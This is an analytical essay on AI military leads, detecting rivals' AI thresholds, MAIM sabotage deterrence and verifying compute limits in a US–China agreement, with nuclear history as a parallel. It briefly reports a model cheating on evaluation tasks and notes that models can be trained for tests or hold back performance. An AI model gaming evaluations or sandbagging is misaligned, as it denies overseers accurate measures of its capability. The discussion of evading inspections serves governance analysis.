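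The military value of a lead in AI depends on how much strength each gain in capability adds. If each doubling of capability made a state's armed forces 15 per cent stronger, a 32-fold lead would make them about twice as strong. That is a serious advantage, but many states have been twice as strong as a rival without being able to dictate to it. Nobody knows the real rate, and it surely differs from one kind of weapon to another.

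Building time also matters. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon that takes two years to produce, and the rival reaches the same design four months later. If both build at the same speed, the leader has the weapon to itself for four months, although its AI was briefly 32 times as capable as the rival's. If the rival has better factories, it might finish first.

Nuclear weapons are again an unusual case, because the first bombs went from test to use in three weeks. Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that advanced AI is more like earlier information technology, which can bring strategic surprise only when militaries build it into their systems. Enemies also adapt, as in Ukraine, where both sides began to steer drones through long fibre-optic cables that radio jamming can't interrupt. Cyber operations need much less integration into military systems, so a short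 lead remains easiest to use there.

### When a lead would last

An AI lead will probably be temporary if the leader's acceleration fades within a few months, if rivals can steal or imitate its models, or if the weapons that matter take longer to build than rivals take to catch up. Rivals can clearly steal or imitate models today. Leads in most technologies have also been temporary.

For a lead to last, the leader's acceleration would have to continue for longer than its rivals' lag, its weights would have to be safe from foreign intelligence services, and it would need more chips than its rivals. Even then, it might only stay a fixed distance ahead, as it would if both sides advanced five times as fast.

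A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by using it to stop others from catching up. The United States had that option with the bomb. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall. The United States attacked neither, and both countries built bombs. AI could make prevention more tempting, because remotely corrupting a rival's training runs would do far less harm than a war. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, which also lets it do so with almost no losses. A rival that kept a few working warheads would deny the leader an overwhelming advantage, and probably a decisive one.

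Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine nuclear-armed states and any allies they would really risk a nuclear war to defend. Against every other country, military dominance below the nuclear level could be decisive. A lead too short or too small to overturn the balance between the United States and China could still be enough to defeat one of these other countries.

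## Could rivals see an AI threshold being crossed?

Rivals can sabotage a leader or hurry to catch up only if they know it has pulled ahead. A nuclear test in the open air is fairly easy to detect because the wind carries its radioactive debris across borders. Even so, the United States did not announce the first Soviet test until 25 days after it happened.

### Alert 112

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and kept the test secret. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with paper filters that trapped dust from the air. After three hours at 18,000 feet, one filter gave 85 counts per minute on a radiation counter. According to Northrup and Rock's history of the search, written for the CIA's internal journal, the Air Force investigated any aircraft filter above 50 counts, a limit it had lowered from 100 on 1 August. This filter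 would have passed under the old limit, though another from the same flight gave 153.

This was the detection system's 112th alert. The previous 111 had all come from natural causes such as earthquakes, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. The Navy collected rain, which washes debris out of the air, from metal roofs in Alaska and Washington, DC. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that the Navy's chemists concluded that the nuclear reaction had probably happened no earlier than 24 August.

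Nobody could be certain at first that a bomb had exploded. On 9 September the CIA's director told President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy later highlighted. Seismographs and listening posts had apparently recorded no explosion. A panel of scientists considered other explanations before concluding that it was a bomb, and only later did plutonium in Alaskan rain provide further evidence against a reactor accident. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute mentions senior officials who still "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and who needed more evidence before they accepted it.

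Intelligence analysts had also missed signs that the Soviet Union was nearing a bomb. CIA agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making distilled calcium, which helps to extract uranium metal from ore, but the office that wrote the estimates failed to consider this. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, that office still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

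The United States therefore saw the threshold only after the Soviet Union had crossed it. That was soon enough to respond by building more weapons, but too late to stop the Soviet Union from building the bomb.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, depends on early warning. They describe escalating responses that start with spying and move on to hidden sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. If every government expected its project to be disabled before completion, none would have much reason to start one.

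MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state would act against a research project before it produced what the state feared. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike. They add in a footnote that for countries without a recognised right to nuclear weapons, the red line is building them, and that this line is also quite clear and visible.

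Building a bomb is a better comparison for MAIM than launching a missile, since MAIM's red line is also meant to stop a rival from acquiring something. But the line against building a bomb is less clear than Wildeford and Delaney suggest. American and Israeli leaders drew it in different places for Iran, and South Africa built six warheads in secret. MAIM therefore needs a red line at least as good as the one for Iran, but it need not be as plain as a missile launch. Governments disagreed about how much uranium was too much for Iran to have, but for many years inspectors could measure how much there was.

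### What a red line has to do

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives a more systematic version of the objection. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI altogether, so it shares the aim of deterring such projects. It lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Three of them concern the red line:

- A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
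- Other states can monitor the line.
- They can communicate it clearly.

The other four are about whether the threat is believable and severe enough, and whether the threatened state responds to the prospect of harm at all.

Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research, carried out by thousands of AIs, as an example of a red line. MIRI's main worry is that this line would be crossed too late. Once AIs can do all the research, their owner may need very little time to use them to develop a decisive weapon, such as one that disables a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would have to notice and respond within that time.

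A state might also be able to do what its rivals fear without crossing the line. If Tadepalli is right, it could get runaway progress without automating the last research task. It might also gain a dangerous advantage in cyber operations through ordinary improvement, with no recursion.

Governments could set the threshold earlier, at the skills that would make automated research possible. MIRI replies that developers don't build those skills separately. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended this. A threshold set that early would therefore cover commercial products, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to keep.

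Monitoring is even harder from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so they needn't rely only on spies. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing that it can't see without the inspections. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but this would look like blackmail and would be hard to keep from escalating. Imperfect spying might still support a threat strong enough to win some access, though the weaker the spying, the more a government would have to bluff.

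A line that governments can state clearly may still mean little. In a statement that Field and colleagues cite, an international group of AI scientists said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. An AI that rewrote the code for training its successor would comply if an engineer approved each change. Negotiators would have to define how much the engineer must understand before the approval counts, and a foreign government would have to find out whether the engineer had understood that much.

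### Crossing a line in slices

MIRI raises the problem that strategists call salami slicing, as do Wildeford and Delaney. A state moves towards the forbidden act in steps that are each too small to justify a response. AI research fits this pattern even if nobody intends it, because each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last.

A rival government would find it awkward to choose when to act. AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose by an average of 5 percentage points a month between March and August 2026, to 26 per cent. If a rival had known each month's figure and believed that the danger lay somewhere above 20 per cent, it would have had to explain to its public and its allies why 21 per cent justified an attack on American data centres when 16 per cent had not. If it let the share reach 26 per cent without objecting, it would find it harder to object at 31 per cent.

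A red line can be useful even when progress is gradual. Uranium enrichment is gradual, and governments still attach consequences to reaching 20 per cent. They can do so because two laboratories that analyse the same sample get nearly the same answer. But Anthropic's figure for the share of its work that is automated depends on how its staff divide the work into tasks and what they count as high-level supervision, so another company could get a very different figure from the same work.

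A developer can also make a model more capable after training it. MIRI says this can come from further training or from software that lets the model act as an agent, and that even developers can't fully foresee the gains. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came from better software around an unchanged model. An inspector who had tested the model with the plainer software would have had accurate but outdated results. Sabotaging a training run wouldn't help at that stage, because training would already be over.

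### False alarms

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) considers what could happen if a state misjudged a rival's AI work. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, and attack a project meant only to provide ordinary cloud computing. Or American spies might miss an important new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

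Arnold thinks such mistakes are likely for four reasons. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but watching them doesn't show improvements in algorithms. Progress may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. The work is spread over many sites, and at least a dozen laboratories are developing leading models in the United States alone. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who can see how far a rival has got can often steal the method too.

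His example of a surprise is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was far cheaper to develop than its American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. But DeepSeek published the model, so the surprise was partly a failure to follow a company that was not hiding, much like the overlooked reports of calcium in 1949. The speed argument is weaker because Arnold supports it with a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within minutes, hours or days, while most of the models of automated research described earlier give months or years.

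How often an alarm would be right depends on how rare the real event is. Let p be the chance that a given project really is a bid for dominance, h the chance that spies raise the alarm if it is, and f the chance that they raise it if it isn't. Then the chance that an alarm is real is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that one project in 20 is a real bid, that spies catch 90 per cent of real bids, and that they wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the other projects. Only 32 per cent of the projects they report would be real bids. Cutting false suspicions to 1 per cent would raise that share to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare event, so a fairly good intelligence service can still be wrong about most of the projects it reports.

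The American detection system of 1949 had a far worse record, with 111 false alarms before the real one. These did little harm, because the Air Force responded to an alarm by sending more aircraft and testing more samples. It could halve the limit that triggered an alarm, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a test. A government that responded to each alarm with a cyberattack or a missile would have to set a higher limit and so miss more real cases. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder reduce this problem, since more spying does little harm if the alarm is false, but each further check takes time.

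### Months, and discernible

Hendrycks replied to Wildeford and Delaney that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage," a reply MIRI also quotes. He adds that states could revise their red lines over time and discuss them through official and unofficial channels.

He is probably right about the months. But the first few months are the best time to stop a recursion, and if the lower estimates of feedback strength are right, those months would look much like ordinary progress. Stronger feedback would be easier to spot, but it would also let the leader pull away faster.

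Delay lets a fast-moving leader get much further ahead. In the earlier example of a leader that advances five times as fast as its rival, the lead doubles every month. If a government took as long to confirm the first sign as the Americans took to announce the Soviet test, the lead would nearly double in that time.

Spies might see a recursion sooner than outside testers would, though, because thousands of AIs doing research would need a great deal of computing power, and the human researchers would know that their jobs had changed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a hidden flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected news to get out through leaks and boasting, although most expected the best research systems to stay private. This is the best argument that rivals could see enough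 for MAIM to work, and it rests on people's behaviour rather than on any test of the models.

It also depends on security staying poor. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, concedes that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thinks this isn't yet a problem, because security is terrible and only a few data centres train the leading models, but expects it to become one. Anthropic and others recommend stronger security to stop thieves from taking model weights, but this would also shut out foreign spies whose reports might reassure a nervous rival. Under MAIM, losing those reports could make an attack based on a false alarm more likely.

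### Three answers for one model

Developers and testers with direct access to a model also struggle to measure it near a threshold. In 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by passing a task in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures can only lengthen the estimated horizon.

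The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress, or nearly three times the average gap between American and Chinese models. If a treaty had set a red line at 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it by one reading and above it by the other two. Both higher readings also exceed the 16 hours up to which METR considers its tasks reliable.

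No rule for scoring attempts that exploit a flaw in the test is clearly right. A government interested in automated research might count such an attempt as a failure, because it doesn't show that the model can do the intended work. A government worried about cyberattacks might care more about the cheating than the task, because it fears a model that can find unintended ways through a computer system.

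Companies have also changed their own verdicts within days or weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2. Even a spy who copied every internal document would therefore have found conflicting verdicts.

### Precision and risk

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even the supporters saw difficulties. A forecasting researcher described the main one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it stands for. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger directly, but inspectors would have nothing to measure. They could check a limit on a particular test score, but a model could be dangerous while scoring below the limit or harmless above it.

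Other interviewees raised practical objections. One was that any definition of self-improvement might cover routine work, such as making a compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) run faster. A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another interviewee warned that a red line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be worthless. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated, partly because they doubted that anyone could choose the right threshold in advance.

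Nuclear red lines also rely on precise figures that don't exactly match the risk. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, for example, is twice the amount that can be enough for a bomb. That gap is tolerable because it stays roughly constant. Physicists know about how wrong the figure is, and a government can't make 4 kg of plutonium look like 2 by preparing for the inspection. With AI, the gap can widen after governments agree on a line, because developers can train a model for the test, hold back its best performance, or improve it in ways the test doesn't cover. MIRI concludes that states should base red lines on physical inputs, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, instead of on capabilities.

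### A threshold nobody sees

None of this is evidence against an AI threshold. The Soviet Union had the bomb on 29 August 1949, and would have had it even if the filters had caught nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor ask that a milestone be observable, which is a good test of whether other governments can base their policies on it but a poor test of whether the owner can now do something new to them.

Secrecy changes what the owner gains. Stalin wanted to hide his nuclear test because he feared the Americans would speed up their own programme, and their discovery of it did help prompt a call for enormous military spending. A secret weapon can't deter rivals, but it can surprise them. A state that crossed an AI threshold unseen would be in the same position, with time to prepare an attack or extend its lead before anyone responded.

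This is the worst case for MAIM, because the rival would have no reason to escalate until the advantage was already in use. Governments could also frighten each other without crossing any threshold, if each believed that one was near and that it would not see the other cross it. A red line based on AI capability is therefore a weak trigger for sabotage, even if the danger it is meant to mark is real.

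## How does the answer change what an agreement on AI must verify?

Inspectors never find everything, so governments negotiating an agreement have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. For AI, that depends on whether a small violation could change the balance of power. In nuclear diplomacy, the standard of proof is looser for states with arsenals than for states without them.

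### Cheating that matters militarily

Arms controllers usually call the looser standard "adequate verification". Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, used President Reagan's word, "effective", and explained it in a December 1987 speech about the new Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. He said the United States needed to find out, in time to respond, whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file, reproduces the speech.

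Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. Only a right to inspect any place at any time could have come close to ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. He thought the risk acceptable because the Soviet army could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed. Some officials were less confident. A newspaper report in the same file describes a dispute inside the Pentagon over whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20 missiles than the 650 it declared.

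The treaty's later record mostly supports Nitze. In *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005), David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reviewed the American government's list of Soviet violations and judged that none of the six definite ones was militarily significant. In one, Soviet crews briefly parked missiles outside two sites where they were due to destroy them. A seventh, probable violation was more serious. The Soviet Union had not declared 72 shorter-range missiles it had supplied to allies in Eastern Europe, and Washington learned of them only in 1990. But by then the Soviet Union was destroying 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads.

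In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker expanded Nitze's definition to require that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if none of them posed an immediate risk.

### One weapon's worth of material

The IAEA's agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons set a different objective, "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material (quoted in Larrimore 2012, *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*). According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time inspectors have for detection should roughly match the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA gives these estimates of conversion time.

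| Material a state diverts | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has the factories it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The IAEA may accept slower detection in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

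The agency also prepares for two kinds of diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once, so inspectors visit between the annual counts. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the accounting period, so inspectors check whether the material accounts balance.

### Which standard fits AI?

If strategic value rises smoothly with capability, as Horowitz and Kahn think, adequate verification should be enough. A party that secretly trained a model that scored 2 points higher on the Epoch index than the agreement allowed would gain about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, which its rivals could probably tolerate.

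But Nitze's reason for tolerating hidden missiles doesn't carry over well to AI. A developer can test a secret model, and an intelligence agency can practise with it, inside the developer's data centre without satellites detecting either. Small gains could also accumulate if the advantage from AI never plateaus, so Baker's extra requirement would matter more than it did for missiles.

If strategic value rises steeply at some level of capability, one hidden project could be enough, and an agreement would need something like timely detection. The safety margin would depend on breakout time, the time a state needs to get from a permitted position to a forbidden capability. Inspectors are in time only if

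time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

A step in the growth rate is harder to guard against, because breakout time shrinks as the permitted level approaches the step. Suppose the danger begins when AI research sustains itself, and the last four doublings of capability before that point take four, three, two and one months, because better AI speeds up each one. If the agreement lets companies get within four doublings of the danger, a cheater needs ten months to reach it. If the limit is three doublings away, the cheater needs six months. At two doublings it needs three months, and at one doubling it needs one month.

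An inspectorate that took five months to detect and respond to a breach would act in time only if the limit were at least three doublings below the danger. If every doubling took four months, two doublings would be enough. Companies would press governments to raise the limit so they could sell better products, and each increase would shorten the warning.

### How long would a forbidden training run take?

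For a rough idea of breakout time, suppose that an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and that each hidden chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. These are round numbers for illustration. A run of F operations on n chips that each perform s operations per second takes

t = F / (n × s)

With 10,000 chips, that is 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. With 100,000 chips it is about nine and a half months.

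Those times would shrink. Each year, developers currently need about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same result, so a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train now would take about a third of that in a year. The table shows how long the cheater would need to train an equally capable model if the run began later.

| Hidden chips | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 2 years | Start in 3 years |
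|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 10.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 3.2 months | 32 days | 11 days |

Nobody has run an AI inspectorate, so any figure for its speed is a guess. Suppose inspectors take six months to find and confirm a violation, and governments take another three months to stop it. That would be fast enough to stop the 100,000-chip project with two weeks to spare if the project started now, but far too slow if it started a year from now. The 10,000-chip project would be stopped in time if it started within the next two years, but not if it started in three.

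The eight-year figure also makes the small project look safer than it is, since a cheater doesn't have to start at once. If it waits w years for better algorithms and then trains, it finishes after

w + 7.9 / 3ʷ years

A cheater would get its model soonest by waiting about two years and then training for about eleven months. It would finish in 2.9 years, rather than the 7.9 years it would need if it started training immediately, and its chips could do legal work until training began. In the IAEA's terms, this would be an abrupt diversion. At this rate of improvement, waiting is always faster than starting a run that would take much longer than eleven months.

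The calculation assumes the cheater keeps up with the best algorithms. That might be too pessimistic, because an agreement that stopped large training runs would probably also slow algorithmic research, and a secret project can't recruit openly.

Inspectors would have a better chance of finding hardware than algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. If each chip and its cooling used about a kilowatt, 100,000 chips would need 100 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. A 10-megawatt site would be much easier to pass off as an ordinary data centre.

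Inspectors could also count chips. If a country had 2 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 20,000 would need four years to do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If they could account for only 95 per cent, the missing 100,000 would need nine and a half months. In this respect an AI threshold might be easier to guard than the nuclear one. Plutonium metal can be made into a bomb component in about a week, but the missing chips would have to run for months to produce anything, at least until the algorithms improve.

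### Drawing the line early

Governments dealt with a similar problem in uranium enrichment by drawing a line at 20 per cent, well short of a weapon. Above that level, the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn the material into weapon components falls from months to weeks or days. An agreement on AI could likewise set its legal limit far below the capability that governments fear.

In the same example, suppose the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP and a cheater can continue training a legal model instead of starting from nothing. If the limit is 9 × 10²⁶, the cheater can do nine-tenths of the work legally, and 10,000 hidden chips can finish the rest in nine and a half months. If the limit is 10²⁶, finishing takes 7.1 years. Cutting the limit again, to 10²⁵, adds only about nine months.

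The lower limit also stays safe for longer. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls to 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two years, and from then on a company could legally train one under the higher limit. It takes more than four years to fall to the lower limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Several laws already use thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds trigger extra duties but don't forbid anything.

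In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a Compute Pause Button, a compute limit that would stop a training run altogether. It would combine limits built into chips with a register of chip locations, checks on buyers, and controls on exports and production. They concede that the hardware isn't ready.

They mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a limit on the capacity of a computing cluster. The capacity limit would not by itself prevent forbidden runs, because a cluster just under it, working at full speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours and 10²⁷ in under four months. Inspectors could use the capacity limit to decide which sites to visit, but they would still have to check what the machines were doing.

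The main argument for limiting compute is that inspectors can measure it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a model is dangerous. FLOP can be counted, but they measure an input to a model, not how dangerous it is.

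### Why compute limits age, and what they miss

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest that an expert panel should revise the threshold regularly, and note that the European Commission can already update the one in the AI Act without full parliamentary approval. They propose using broad capability tests to decide when a revision is needed. If a developer matched an earlier model's performance with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold.

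This would be hard to do between rivals. Each cut to the limit would ban training runs that were legal the year before, and the country whose companies were closer to the limit would lose more. The IAEA has an easier task because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds. The tests are also unreliable for the strongest models, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a large safety margin until testing improves.

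A limit on training runs would also not cover gains that developers make afterwards, such as GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that their own approach would not catch them.

How much this matters depends on which threshold governments fear. A limit on training compute would be a poor defence against a specialised biological or cyber model. It would work better against automated AI research, which needs far more chips. But the agreement would then have to limit the compute a developer uses for research as well as the size of its training runs.

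A cheater could also spread its work over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, names distributed training and algorithmic progress as developments that could make verification much harder. Distributed training would resemble a protracted diversion of uranium, in which each small act looks harmless by itself. The IAEA guards against such diversion by accounting for the whole stock, and for AI that would mean tracking chips instead of looking for large training runs. Sastry and colleagues list an international register of AI chips among their options.

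Inspectors would still need to know what the registered chips were doing, which companies would not want to reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study that starts from an IAEA framework, warns that even a few kilobytes of output from a monitoring system could leak algorithms or training data. When the IAEA gets an ambiguous result, it can count a facility's material again, although this is slow and expensive. Inspectors could not recheck a finished computation in this way unless they had kept a record of it.

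The strictest proposals put the line even earlier. MIRI would draw red lines at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, would let the United States and China each run its own verification effort using its intelligence services. A joint technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which would help most in exposing a project small enough to hide from satellites.

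All of these proposals make every party give up useful technology to gain warning time. If the critics are right that AI has no sudden step in capability, much of that sacrifice would be unnecessary and a loose limit that tolerates some cheating would be better, but if they are wrong, such a limit could fail within months. The cost of an early limit is also easier to see than its benefit, because companies would lose sales every year while the danger remained a forecast.

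### What governments have agreed to so far

Neither the United States nor China has accepted anything close to this. The American account of President Trump's September 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy between rivals and the risk of accidental escalation. They could help prevent a false alarm, but they set no limits on either side.

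David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects anything stronger. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons during the Cold War and said on Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is right that no inspector can yet verify a promise about what a model can do, but a promise not to operate a 100-megawatt data centre without inspectors is much easier to check.

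Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the think tank NIPP (2026), predict that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while courts would make American companies obey it. They cite Soviet behaviour under nuclear treaties as a precedent. The Soviet Union did cheat, for example by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Hafemeister judged that the radar had no military significance as a defence against American missiles. The Soviet record is therefore reassuring only if small violations of an AI agreement would matter as little.

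Seth Center, who led the American delegation to AI talks with China in 2024, is also wary. In WVIA's interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the Chinese side was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage and did not take the risks seriously. He thinks more Chinese researchers take them seriously now, but also that Beijing might see American worries about safety as a chance to sell its own models abroad.

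Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms-control negotiators and reported that they don't expect a US–China treaty on AI. In July 2026, Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* had cited Jeremie Harris's views as a sign that people hostile to China might come to favour treaties. He later told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty had no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly with each other after an AI disaster, such as a month-long blackout that kills two million people. Trump would then need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to verify that doesn't exist today.

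A deal made in the weeks after a disaster could use only verification methods that somebody had already built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that testing and installing them would take substantial time. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects even a looser, layered arrangement between the two countries to take at least one to two years, partly because China has no agency clearly in charge of assessing the most advanced models. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the time needed for the hidden 100,000-chip run would fall from nine and a half months to 32 days over two years of talks.
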